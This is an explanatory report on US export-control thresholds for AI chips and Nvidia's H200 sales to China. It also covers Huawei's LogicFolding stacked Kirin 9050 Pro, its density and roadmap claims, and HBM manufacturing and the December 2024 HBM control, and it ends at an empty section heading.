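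BIS defines memory bandwidth broadly. The definition includes DRAM inside and outside the package, and any connection to DRAM that the seller has not already counted as a link to other chips. A designer who bonds DRAM directly onto the processor still has to count its full bandwidth. The definition does not cover SRAM, the faster but bulkier memory that designers build into logic dies. A chip that kept a model in stacked SRAM could therefore read it far faster than 6,500 gigabytes a second without reaching the limit. SRAM holds much less data per die than HBM, so a large model would need many such chips.

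### Where H200 sales stand

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipments to China of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and that its sales forecast included none. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Sales of these products in China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said how much of this came from the H200.

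A sale needed permission from both Washington and Beijing. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States. Beijing then restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The chips in Hong Kong have about the same total TPP as four million H20s.

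The halt was still in place on 30 November, when the state-run Global Times quoted analysts who expected it to speed up the move to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026). A White House adviser had said the day before that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. On 1 December Jensen Huang, by then reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). In early December it was unclear whether his return would restart shipments. The US rule still allows case-by-case review, so for now the decisions of Nvidia and the Chinese government limit sales more than the ceiling does.

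### What stacking does to the numbers

Huawei's LogicFolding splits a logic circuit over two tiers of silicon bonded face to face, which shortens the wires between its parts. The number of multipliers stays the same, so TPP doesn't change unless the clock speed does. The effect on performance density depends on which area TPP is divided by. That choice matters for a chip with the H20's ratings, which are close to the limits.

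| | One die | Two tiers, both counted | Two tiers, only the footprint counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 2,368 | 2,368 |
| Area (mm²) | 814 | 2 × 407 = 814 | 407 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Place in 3A090 | outside | outside | b |

BIS's definition includes "all die area of logic dies", so the middle column applies as long as both tiers are made with a non-planar process. Folding a chip changes neither its TPP nor its performance density. Stacking two complete dies doubles both TPP and area, as placing them side by side would. Two dies with the H20's ratings would have a TPP of 4,736 at the same density of 2.9 and fall under paragraph b.

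Shorter wires raise a chip's rating only if they allow a higher clock speed. If folding let the chip in the table run 2% faster, its TPP would pass 2,400 and the chip would come under paragraph b. Neither number accounts for power consumption or the time a signal takes to cross the chip. A folded chip that stayed near its peak speed for longer because it produced less heat would do more work at the same TPP.

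Counting every tier also creates an odd incentive to add silicon. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 2,300 on a 400-square-millimetre die. Its density is 5.75, so it falls under paragraph b. The designer then bonds on a second 400-square-millimetre die that holds only fast memory and is made on a cheap, non-planar 14 nm process. The chip now runs models faster because it fetches less data from outside the chip, but its density falls to 2.9 and 3A090 no longer covers it. If the second die had been made on a planar 28 nm process, its area would not have counted and the chip would have stayed under control.

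Such cases arise only for TPPs between 1,600 and 4,800, the only range where density affects whether a chip is controlled. Every leading AI chip is far above that range, and the January 2026 ceiling has no density limit. For a stacked chip on the scale of the H200 or the Ascend 910C, TPP and memory bandwidth matter. The limit on HBM sold by itself uses a different measure, and foundries and packaging companies also have to check transistor counts.

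### Whether other thresholds would work better

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), two computer architects at Princeton University, studied how fast a chip can be while staying within the thresholds. They worked out which features the rules limit, searched the possible designs that comply, and estimated how fast each would run a large language model, treating the two stages of that process separately. In prefill, the chip reads the user's prompt, many words at once, and arithmetic speed matters most. In decoding, it writes the answer one fragment at a time and mostly waits for data from memory.

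Their best compliant designs were 4% faster at prefill and 27% faster at decoding than the restricted chip they took as a baseline. A designer can therefore obey the limits and still outperform a chip that the limits are meant to keep out. The larger gain is in decoding, as expected when the rules cap arithmetic but not memory, and the H20 shows the same pattern in a real product. The results come from models of unbuilt chips, and they cover running language models, not training them. A design 27% faster than the baseline may also be far behind the newest chips on the American market.

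Ning and Wentzlaff propose that regulators start from a chip's architecture. Theoretical arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a given job, because designs with the same TPP can differ widely in memory. For example, the H100 and H200 have the same TPP and density, but the H200 can generate text for a single user about 40% faster. When Ning and Wentzlaff combined the existing measures with limits on architectural features, the spread in predicted performance among chips in the same class became up to 42.4 times narrower. A regulator using such a measure could predict fairly well how the chips allowed under a given limit would perform.

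They would also replace the question of how a company markets a chip. Regulators could instead define and exempt designs that suit games and are inherently slow at AI. For *A Growing Yard*, CSET checked more than 900 chips against the present criteria and found that some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, could need licences too. CSET suspects that BIS either did not mean to control CPUs this way or did not expect them to reach the limits for years. A thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, adds that the current rules seem to conflict with the way architects normally design chips. The H20 supports this, since it uses 814 square millimetres for a job that could fit on 122.

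More detailed thresholds would give companies more to calculate and officials more to verify, and exporters already found the 2022 test hard to apply. A limit that fits today's language models could also miss a new type of chip, such as one that runs on SRAM alone. The January 2026 ceiling is a modest step in the direction that Ning and Wentzlaff recommend, since it pairs TPP with memory bandwidth and requires only figures that companies already print on their data sheets.

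Defenders of the existing approach accept that the thresholds are crude but point to what has happened since 2023. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the October 2023 update as closing loopholes in the first rule. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* calls the controls effective but says they need continued updates and stronger enforcement, though it is mainly concerned with factories and tools. Nvidia's chips support the defenders' argument, since the company cut no 16-bit arithmetic performance to comply with the 2022 test but cut 85% to comply with the 2023 test. Huang complained last year that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He had a commercial reason to say so, but he would have had little to complain about if Nvidia could easily design around the thresholds.

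This evidence is strongest for training, which depends heavily on arithmetic. It is weaker for running models, because the 23.6-fold gap between the B300 and the H20 is in TPP, the quantity the thresholds limit. The B300's memory bandwidth, at 8 terabytes a second, was only twice the H20's. The H200 has since narrowed that gap to 1.7 times because BIS chose a ceiling that lets it through, not because a designer found a way around the rule.

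## Stacking logic dies to shorten signal paths

Folding a logic circuit over two layers of silicon leaves a chip's TPP unchanged, so it barely affects how the chip measures against the US thresholds. The technique's value to Chinese companies depends on how much speed and density designers can gain by placing the same transistors closer together. In September 2026 Huawei began selling the first phone processor built this way, the Kirin 9050 Pro, so outsiders can now check some of the company's claims against the chip itself.

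### Why distance costs time

A wire on a chip resists current and stores charge, so it has both a resistance R and a capacitance C. A signal is a change in voltage, and the voltage at the far end of the wire changes only after enough current has flowed through the resistance to charge the capacitance. This delay is proportional to the time constant τ = R × C. Doubling the wire's length doubles both R and C, so the delay quadruples.

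Plausible round values for a wire in a middle wiring layer are 10 ohms of resistance and 0.2 femtofarads of capacitance per micrometre. Over 100 micrometres, R is 1,000 ohms and C is 20 femtofarads, so their product τ is 20 picoseconds. The far end reaches half its final voltage after about 0.38τ, or 8 picoseconds, which is similar to the time a logic gate takes to switch. Over 500 micrometres, the same wire takes 190 picoseconds. At 3.1 GHz a clock cycle lasts 323 picoseconds, so the delay from that one wire would take up more than half the cycle.

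Designers reduce the delay in long wires with repeaters, small amplifiers that divide a wire into short sections. Delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of its square, but the repeaters take up space and use energy.

Shrinking transistors doesn't fix the delay in long wires. Halving a wire's width and height cuts its cross-section to a quarter, which roughly quadruples its resistance per micrometre, while its capacitance per micrometre barely changes. Short wires between neighbouring transistors get shorter as the transistors shrink, but wires that cross a whole block often stay the same length because designers fill the freed space with more circuits. In a one-megabit block of SRAM, wiring and communication account for more than 70% of the delay, according to Huawei's figures in Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines "τ Scaling" vision for the post-Moore semiconductor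 era* (2026).

Huawei has built a general theory on this observation. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, He Tingbo (2026), who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, proposes that the industry measure progress by the reduction of τ at every level, from a transistor that switches in picoseconds to a data centre that responds in about a second. She posted the paper on the Chinese preprint server ChinaXiv in May 2026 and revised it in July, and *Science China Information Sciences* published it in its August issue. Deng (2026), in *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*, notes that papers on ChinaXiv have not yet gone through peer review. The measurements all come from Huawei, so they are not independent even though a journal has published them.

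The theory's formula is τ(n+1) = τ(n)/α, where α is the speed-up from one generation to the next. He Tingbo puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI. Because α varies by product, the law is hard to refute. The phone figure must include more than clock speed, since Huawei's roadmap never raises the clock of the main Kirin core by more than about 16% in a year. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a SemiAnalysis teardown of the previous Kirin chip, note that the rest of the industry calls the same approach system-technology co-optimisation.

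### How Huawei folds a circuit

In each clock cycle, a signal must travel from one storage cell through a chain of logic gates to the next storage cell. The slowest of these routes, the critical path, sets a block's maximum clock speed. Huawei's engineers begin by finding the longest and slowest routes in the busiest parts of the processor. 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* reports that Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chips, explained at an October briefing that in a CPU these routes often run between the core and its L1 and L2 caches, the small, fast memories nearest to it.

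Designers then split the block across two tiers, so that circuits that were far apart on a plane sit above one another. Dividing a square block into two stacked square tiers, each with half the original area, shortens a wire across the block by roughly 29%. Without repeaters, the wire's delay roughly halves.

Huawei's results are in this range. Wires on folded paths were 20% shorter on typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths, He Tingbo reported in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). In one block, the wiring that distributes the clock signal shrank by 28%, and the number of clock buffers, the repeaters along that wiring, fell from 43,600 to 19,000. Clock signals reach different parts of a block at slightly different times, so designers have to leave a margin. Huawei says folding cut the difference in arrival times by a quarter on a representative core.

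The two tiers start as separate wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring. A manufacturer polishes both surfaces flat, aligns the wafers face to face, presses them together and slowly heats them. Chemical bonds form between the oxide surfaces, and the copper pads set into each surface expand and fuse. This process, called hybrid bonding, needs no solder.

Many stacked processors are made by die-to-wafer bonding, in which a machine places individual dies on a wafer. He Tingbo says this method is accurate to the micrometre level. Huawei instead bonds whole wafers because the equipment derives from wafer-processing machines, which already align patterns to within a few nanometres. Its process keeps the alignment error between wafers below 0.5 micrometres. Huawei says it reached its current pad spacing with 40 nm-generation tools, so the pads themselves need neither EUV machines nor the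 most capable DUV ones.

Power and outside signals still have to reach the upper tier. The Chinese review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice open a Kirin 9050 Pro and counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes that pass through the lower die. The TSVs and the clear space around them take up about 8% of that die's usable area, according to Bùi in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*.

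Each vertical connection also adds a little resistance and capacitance, so a fold is worthwhile only if the shorter wires save more time than the connections add. He Tingbo claims that this is already true for the critical paths of phone chips and their memory, and that the threshold varies by workload.

### How many links a pitch allows

The benefit of folding depends on how closely the bonding pads are spaced. The top wiring layer of the Kirin 9050 Pro has a pitch of 720 nanometres, the distance at which its wires repeat. If the pads are much further apart than the wires, signals have to travel sideways to reach one, which adds wiring that folding should remove. Huawei found that folding works well when the bonding pitch is less than three times the top wiring pitch, or about 2.2 micrometres here. A bonding pitch of 1.5 micrometres is 2.1 times the wiring pitch.

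On a square grid, a pitch of p millimetres gives 1/p² links per square millimetre. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* cites measurements by the chip analyst Kurnal that put the Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies at 120.65 square millimetres each. If later chips are the same size, a full grid of links between their two dies would contain 120.65/p² links.

| Bonding pitch | Links per mm² | Links on 120.65 mm² | Huawei's count |
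|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 µm (2026) | 444,000 | 54 million | 50 million |
| 1 µm (2027) | 1 million | 121 million | more than 100 million |
| 0.72 µm (within three years) | 1.9 million | 233 million | more than 200 million |

Huawei's link counts therefore agree with its stated pitches and with a die size measured by an outsider. Only 10 to 15% of the 50 million links, or 5 to 7.5 million, carry signals. The rest presumably deliver power, serve as spares or just hold the wafers together. The signal links would be 4 to 5 micrometres apart if spread evenly over the die, so the fine grid is most useful where many signals have to cross in a small area.

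Huawei already has chips for 2027 with a one-micrometre pitch, and Xu said in October that the tests so far had met expectations. A pitch of 0.72 micrometres would give every wire in the top layer its own pad. He Tingbo wants to reach 0.48 micrometres later, which would allow links to lower wiring layers too.

### What Huawei counts as density

Huawei's best-known claim is that folding raised transistor density from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre in one generation, without a new manufacturing process. The starting figure comes from the formula

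density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Logic circuits consist of rows of standard cells. Each gate controls two transistors, one of each electrical type, so the formula divides two by the area they occupy, which is the gate pitch times the cell height. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres in the Kirin 9030, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes on its N+3 process. That gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre, which confirms Huawei's baseline. They put the dimensions for SMIC's earlier N+2 process at about 63 and 252 nanometres, which gives 126 million, the figure Huawei lists for its 2023 and 2024 chips.

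The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that transistors fill every position. He Tingbo puts the share of the area actually used at 68%, which would reduce Huawei's 155 million to about 105 million. Foundries usually quote a weighted average of a simple and a complex cell, and by that measure Ahmad and Wagner rate N+3 at 113.4 million and TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million. Huawei's figures of 155 million and 238 million are therefore not directly comparable with the ones foundries usually quote.

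The figure of 238 million must be a density over the footprint of the stack, because one layer of N+3 silicon with the same cells as before cannot exceed 155 million, and Huawei says the process did not change. Ahmad and Wagner likewise conclude that Huawei counts all the tiers but divides by a single footprint. He Tingbo's September paper also uses the "projected area of the two-tier stack" to calculate power density. If both tiers cover the full footprint, the density over all the silicon is 119 million, 23% below the old figure.

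Two full N+3 tiers would reach about 310 million. According to Bùi, the upper die is N+3 and the lower one N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. That combination would reach 281 million if both dies were full. If Bùi is right, the lower die adds 83 million, about two-thirds of what its process allows. The shortfall is plausible because the TSVs take up space and Huawei folded only selected parts of the chip.

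The two dies total 241 square millimetres, against about 140 for the single die of the Kirin 9030 in SemiAnalysis's teardown. If the density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre applies to the whole footprint, the new chip has room for about a third more transistors on 72% more silicon. Each chip therefore uses more wafer area, although it takes up less room in the phone.

Three different percentages for the density gain are in circulation:

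- 53.5% is the ratio of 238 to 155. Huawei used it when Xu presented the chip in October, as Global Times (2026) reported.
- 55% is the figure in He Tingbo's papers. It may simply come from unrounded inputs, since 238 divided by the 154 that follows from SemiAnalysis's measurements gives a gain of 54.6%.
- 28% appears in iXBT's *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026), which credits the website Huawei Central and gives no method. It does not follow from the published densities. The only 28% in He Tingbo's September paper is the reduction in clock wiring on one block, so someone may have confused the two.

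The same iXBT report puts the new chip's performance 42% above that of the previous processor. Huawei claimed that gain for the whole phone, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Huawei compared the phone with the Mate XTs, which TrendForce notes has the Kirin 9020, a chip from two generations earlier.

### What outsiders found in the chip

Geekerwan's cross-section shows two dies joined face to face, copper to copper. Kurnal's photographs show that both measure 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, and wafer-to-wafer bonding requires dies of identical size. Huawei is therefore selling a phone with hybrid-bonded logic. The teardown reports do not compare it with any phone chip of this kind on the market from TSMC or Intel.

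It is less clear how much logic Huawei has folded. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, nearly every block spans both dies, but the lower die holds mostly cache and input/output circuits. In the largest CPU core, the arithmetic units are on the upper die, and the L1 and L2 caches lie directly beneath the circuits that read from them. This fits Xu's account of the critical paths. It also means the first product mostly puts logic above memory. Splitting a multiplier or other dense logic between the two dies is harder, and the photographs show little sign of it.

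The clock speed is the clearest evidence that folding makes circuits faster. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* notes that Huawei's main CPU core went from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, a 12.7% increase, after gaining only 0.15 GHz over the three previous generations. If the upper die is on N+3, that core uses the same generation of transistors as before. However, He Tingbo attributes more than 5% of the processor's performance to a separate technique that adjusts clock timing after manufacture.

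Larger gains in other blocks are harder to attribute to folding because Huawei also changed their designs. Xu claimed 25% more CPU performance, 40% more GPU performance and 140% more computing power in the neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models, compared with the Kirin 9030 Pro. IT之家 reports that Huawei doubled the GPU's compute units and cache. The NPU went from one large core and two small ones to four large cores.

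Huawei's NPU figures roughly separate the two effects. The old unit performs 29 trillion operations a second, and the new one matches it at a clock speed 63% lower, so it does about 2.7 times as much work per clock cycle. At full speed the new unit reaches 70 trillion operations a second, 2.4 times as many as the old one, which implies a clock about 11% slower. All of the extra peak speed therefore came from adding arithmetic circuits. Folding made room for those circuits within the footprint, and Huawei also credits it with large power savings, but the circuits take up extra silicon wherever a designer puts them.

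Huawei still trails its rivals. Ahmad and Wagner found Apple's M5 performance core 2.7 times as fast as the Kirin 9030's main core on integer work. If the new core gained Huawei's full 25% on the same test, Apple's would still be more than twice as fast. The research firm Bernstein estimates that the Kirin 9050 Pro is about three years behind Apple's phone chips, down from four for the previous generation, according to IT之家. That would be a substantial gain for one generation, given Huawei's limited access to new manufacturing processes.

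### How new the method is

TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026) argues that Huawei "has simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". It was published a week after Huawei's announcement and three months before the phone went on sale. TechInsights says that engineers have proposed stacked logic for five decades, but that cost and heat kept it from catching on. It leaves open how well China's design software handles folded circuits, and says the country's design software industry could become a major disruptive force.

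The teardown supports part of this criticism. AMD already sells processors with a cache die bonded to a logic die, under the name 3D V-Cache, and Bùi likens the Kirin to them. But the Kirin's links are closer together, which changes what a designer can do with them. He Tingbo says the connections in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips are about 10 micrometres apart, which allows 10,000 per square millimetre, or a forty-fourth of the Kirin's density. That density is enough to attach a finished cache to a finished processor. But the 10-micrometre spacing is nearly 14 times the 720-nanometre pitch of the Kirin's top wiring layer, far above the ratio of three that Huawei considers workable for splitting a block's critical paths.

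TSMC and Intel sell or are preparing similar bonding as SoIC and Foveros Direct. Futurum's *Does Huawei's Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel*, an AI-assisted analysis, judges Huawei's bonding pitch finer than anything either company has shown in volume production. It adds that Huawei uses the method selectively in one chip of its own, whereas TSMC and Intel must make theirs work for dozens of customers with different designs. KOCPC's *Huawei's latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026) lists a pitch of under 15 micrometres for SoIC and about 25 for Foveros, but the second number seems to describe the spacing of TSVs, which is a different measurement.

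A finer bonding pitch does not close Huawei's gap in transistor density, because TSMC's customers can stack dies with much smaller transistors. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's weighted measure of density to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip with a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm one. By that measure, the MI450X would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with about 175 million for the Kirin 9050 Pro. If rivals also adopt Huawei's pitch, they keep their lead in density and gain the shorter wires.

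In October Bloomberg described a patent agreement between Qualcomm and Huawei as a vindication of Huawei's chipmaking. The agreement is weak evidence about folding because it also covers 5G, AI services and optical links, and Tom's Hardware points out that neither company's announcement mentioned LogicFolding.

### The claim of 1.4 nm by 2031

When Huawei presented tau scaling on 25 May, it said that by 2031 its high-end chips would have a transistor density "equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes", in a post quoted in The Tech Outlook's *Huawei presented the Tau (τ) Scaling Law* (2026). TSMC calls its next generation A14, and Intel calls its next generation 14A. KOCPC lists the roadmap behind Huawei's claim as follows.

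| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (million per mm²) | 238 | 252 | 266 | 277 | 292 | over 400 |
| Main core clock (GHz) | 3.1 | 3.39 | 3.71 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

After the 2026 jump, density on the roadmap grows by about 5% a year until 2030, then by at least 37% in a single year. Ahmad and Wagner see three ways to achieve that final increase: a third layer of logic, partial use of EUV, or a very aggressive shrink with DUV. Their 2031 density figure of 295 million looks lower than Huawei's only because they converted the roadmap to the weighted measure.

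Adding a third tier is the most likely route, because He Tingbo expects stacks of three, four and more active tiers over the coming decade. With three tiers, Huawei's target of 400 million works out to 133 million per tier, less than a single N+3 layer already offers. Huawei could therefore meet the target without smaller transistors by using 50% more silicon per unit of footprint than it does now. Each transistor would still switch at about the speed and energy of a 7 nm-class device, and shorter wires could offset only part of that disadvantage.

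The date is also uncertain. He Tingbo's May paper gives 2031 for "400+" in one place but elsewhere describes a rise towards 400 between 2026 and 2035. Chips for 2028 and later existed only as designs when she published the roadmap. At the October briefing, Huawei repeated the 53.5% gain but named no equivalent process node for the Kirin, as 雷峰网 noted.

### What phones do not show about AI chips

According to He Tingbo's theory paper, Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its AI chips until about 2030, in the Ascend 990, and until then the Ascend line, including the 950 of 2026, will rely on multi-die packages and stacking with ordinary connections. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports the same date from the July revision. All measurements of LogicFolding so far come from a phone chip.

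AI processors use much larger dies. Each of the two in the Ascend 910C measures an estimated 665 square millimetres, more than five times the area of a Kirin die. Stacking two dies of that size at the same pitch would need about 300 million links. The stack would also have to shed hundreds of watts instead of a few, and a defect in either die could make both unusable.

The benefit could also be smaller for AI processors. A CPU core has to finish one chain of steps after another, so a shorter critical path speeds it up directly. An AI processor spreads its work over thousands of multipliers and can run them at a modest clock speed, as the Kirin's NPU does. For such a chip, folding mainly offers lower power and more circuits in a given footprint. A designer can also add multipliers by placing a second die beside the first, as Huawei did with the 910C, although signals between the dies then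 take longer.

He Tingbo argues for stacking AI chips because a larger die gains arithmetic faster than bandwidth. Memory and links to other chips connect along the edges, so doubling the sides of a square die gives four times the arithmetic but only twice the bandwidth. Stacking a second layer of multipliers worsens the imbalance, because it doubles the arithmetic without lengthening the edges. She proposes moving memory, power supply and optical links onto the faces of the die, where they can also grow with its area. Huawei has shown that it can bond two logic dies at a fine pitch, but a folded AI chip would also need fast memory bonded on top.

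## High-bandwidth memory and bonding machines

Memory already limits AI chips that have only one layer of logic. The number of operations a chip must do on each byte from memory to be fully used has doubled about every two and a half years, based on the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted to Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies can design their own processors, but the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies them with data came almost entirely from Korean and American suppliers until Washington restricted sales in December 2024.

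### Why AI chips wait for data

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. The weights fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes, while the fast memory on the processor die holds far less than one gigabyte. The chip therefore has to read them from HBM again for every token (a word or a fragment of one) it generates. If W is the size of the weights and B is the memory bandwidth, a single user can get at most B ÷ W tokens a second.

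Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on any of the chips below. The figure for the Ascend 950PR, Huawei's newest AI chip, comes from Huawei's September 2025 announcement.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling for one user (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 23 |
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 46 |
| H100 | 3.4 | 49 |
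| H20 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 69 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 114 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 274 |

Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so 69 tokens a second need roughly 10 trillion operations a second. The H200 can do almost 2,000 trillion a second at 8 bits, so serving one user leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

Operators use some of that capacity by serving many users at once, because one pass through the weights can then produce a token for each of them. The chip must also read, for each user, stored intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation, known as the key-value cache. In Llama 3.1 70B this cache grows by about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs K = 2.6 gigabytes. With b users, the ceiling for all of them together is

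tokens per second = b × B ÷ (W + b × K)

An H200 can hold the weights and 27 such conversations. When full, it reads its whole memory 34 times a second and generates about 920 tokens a second in total, while still using less than 7% of its arithmetic capacity. More memory bandwidth speeds up each pass, and more memory capacity makes room for more users.

Model design can raise the generation speed that a given memory bandwidth allows. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so each pass reads much less, although the memory must still hold all of them. Some programs use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

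Fetching data also uses energy. Huawei estimates that data movement takes more than 80% of the energy in AI systems and that data storage accounts for over 70% of their cost, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Huawei gave these estimates while promoting its own plan to shorten data paths.

### The edge problem

In most AI chips the processor and its memory sit side by side on an interposer, an arrangement called 2.5D packaging. The memory stacks have to lie along the processor's edges because the wires between them can only be a few millimetres long. Doubling the area of a square die doubles its arithmetic capacity but lengthens its edges by only 41%. Huawei's plans for stacked AI chips are a response to this imbalance.

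An HBM stack is about 11 millimetres wide, so three fit along a 33-millimetre side of the largest possible die. The H100 has room for three stacks on each of two opposite sides, and Nvidia fills five of the six places. The other two sides carry links to other chips. The B200 joins two dies of about the same size but has room for only eight stacks, a third more than the H100, because the dies lose some of their edge where they meet.

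Nvidia made up the difference with faster stacks. Each stack delivers about 0.67 terabytes a second on the H100, 1.0 on the B200 and 2.4 on Rubin. Total bandwidth rose 2.4-fold from the H100 to the B200, with a factor of 1.6 from using more stacks and 1.5 from faster ones. It rose another 2.4-fold from the B200 to Rubin, all from faster stacks, since both chips have eight. A designer who cannot buy newer HBM must find more processor edge to connect stacks to, by using several smaller processor dies or spreading a job over more chips.

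Huawei predicts that its plan to move memory, power supply and optical links onto the faces of the die could raise the density of AI hardware more than a hundredfold by 2035. The increase depends on bonding and cooling techniques that Huawei has not yet shown in an AI chip.

### How HBM is built and who makes it

Ordinary memory chips send data over a few fast wires. HBM uses many more. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, which together carry about 1.2 terabytes a second at 9.6 gigabits a second each. HBM4, which Rubin uses, has 2,048 connections per stack.

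To build a stack, a manufacturer makes DRAM dies on a wafer, each with thousands of copper-filled TSVs. It then grinds the back of the wafer until it is a few tens of micrometres thick and uses a "reveal etch" to remove the last silicon covering the copper. Finally, it adds tiny solder bumps, cuts the wafer into dies, and stacks eight, twelve or more of them on a base die that handles communication with the processor.

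Samsung and the American company Micron mainly join the layers by thermocompression, in which a machine places each die and applies heat and pressure until the solder melts, with a thin film filling the gaps. SK Hynix, a Korean company, melts all the joints in a stack at once in an oven and then fills the gaps with liquid resin.

SK Hynix had 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Even these companies struggle with tall stacks, which trap heat and have lower yields. SK Hynix told investors this autumn that "demand is indeed overwhelming supply" and that some customers were choosing shorter stacks to get more of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

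### The December 2024 control

BIS placed HBM under paragraph c of 3A090 because Chinese AI chips relied on imported stacks. The limit is a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, calculated as

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package

A stack of HBM3E measures about 121 square millimetres and has a bandwidth density of 10 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, five times the limit. GDDR7, the fast memory on gaming cards, delivers about 128 gigabytes a second from a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of 0.8. BIS said that every HBM stack in production exceeded the limit. It limited density rather than total bandwidth because chip makers could get around a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The limit applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard.

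Paragraph c covers HBM sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor, only the limits on the processor apply, which is why the H20 could be sold in China with fast memory. To stop sellers from exploiting this, BIS excluded only packages whose main function is processing. A stack attached to a simple interface die still counts as HBM.

Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China or Macau, or to any company headquartered there, wherever it operates. BIS presumes approval for foreign companies' operations in China and denial for Chinese companies. Korean-made stacks fall under US law through the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, because the factories that make them use American tools.

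BIS also created a licence exception for HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. In practice this means old products, such as an early HBM2 stack that delivered 256 gigabytes a second from about 92 square millimetres, a density of 2.8. Only suppliers based in the United States or close partner countries can use the exception, and they must sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging site. The finished chip must stay below the 3A090 thresholds, with a narrow exemption for some work at allied companies' sites.

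If the packaging site belongs to a company outside the United States and its partners, it must send the finished chips back to the supplier, who counts the memory stacks in them. If the count differs from the number supplied by more than 1%, the supplier cannot ship more until it resolves the discrepancy, and it must report an unresolved discrepancy to BIS within 60 days. These conditions are meant to catch a packaging company that keeps some of the memory for another customer.

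A second set of limits covers factories that make DRAM. A seller needs a licence for any item subject to US law that it knows will go to a Chinese factory making "advanced-node" DRAM. In December 2024, BIS counted DRAM as advanced-node if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. In January 2025, BIS tightened these limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and added a third, more than 3,000 TSVs per die. The TSV limit covers factories making dies for HBM even if their memory cells are large.

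BIS calculates DRAM density by dividing a stack's capacity by its footprint. A 24-gigabyte HBM3E stack holds 192 gigabits on 121 square millimetres, or 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre, eight times the present limit. Stacking therefore raises the density of memory under this rule, while folding a logic chip into stacked layers leaves its performance density unchanged.

### Chinese HBM in late 2026

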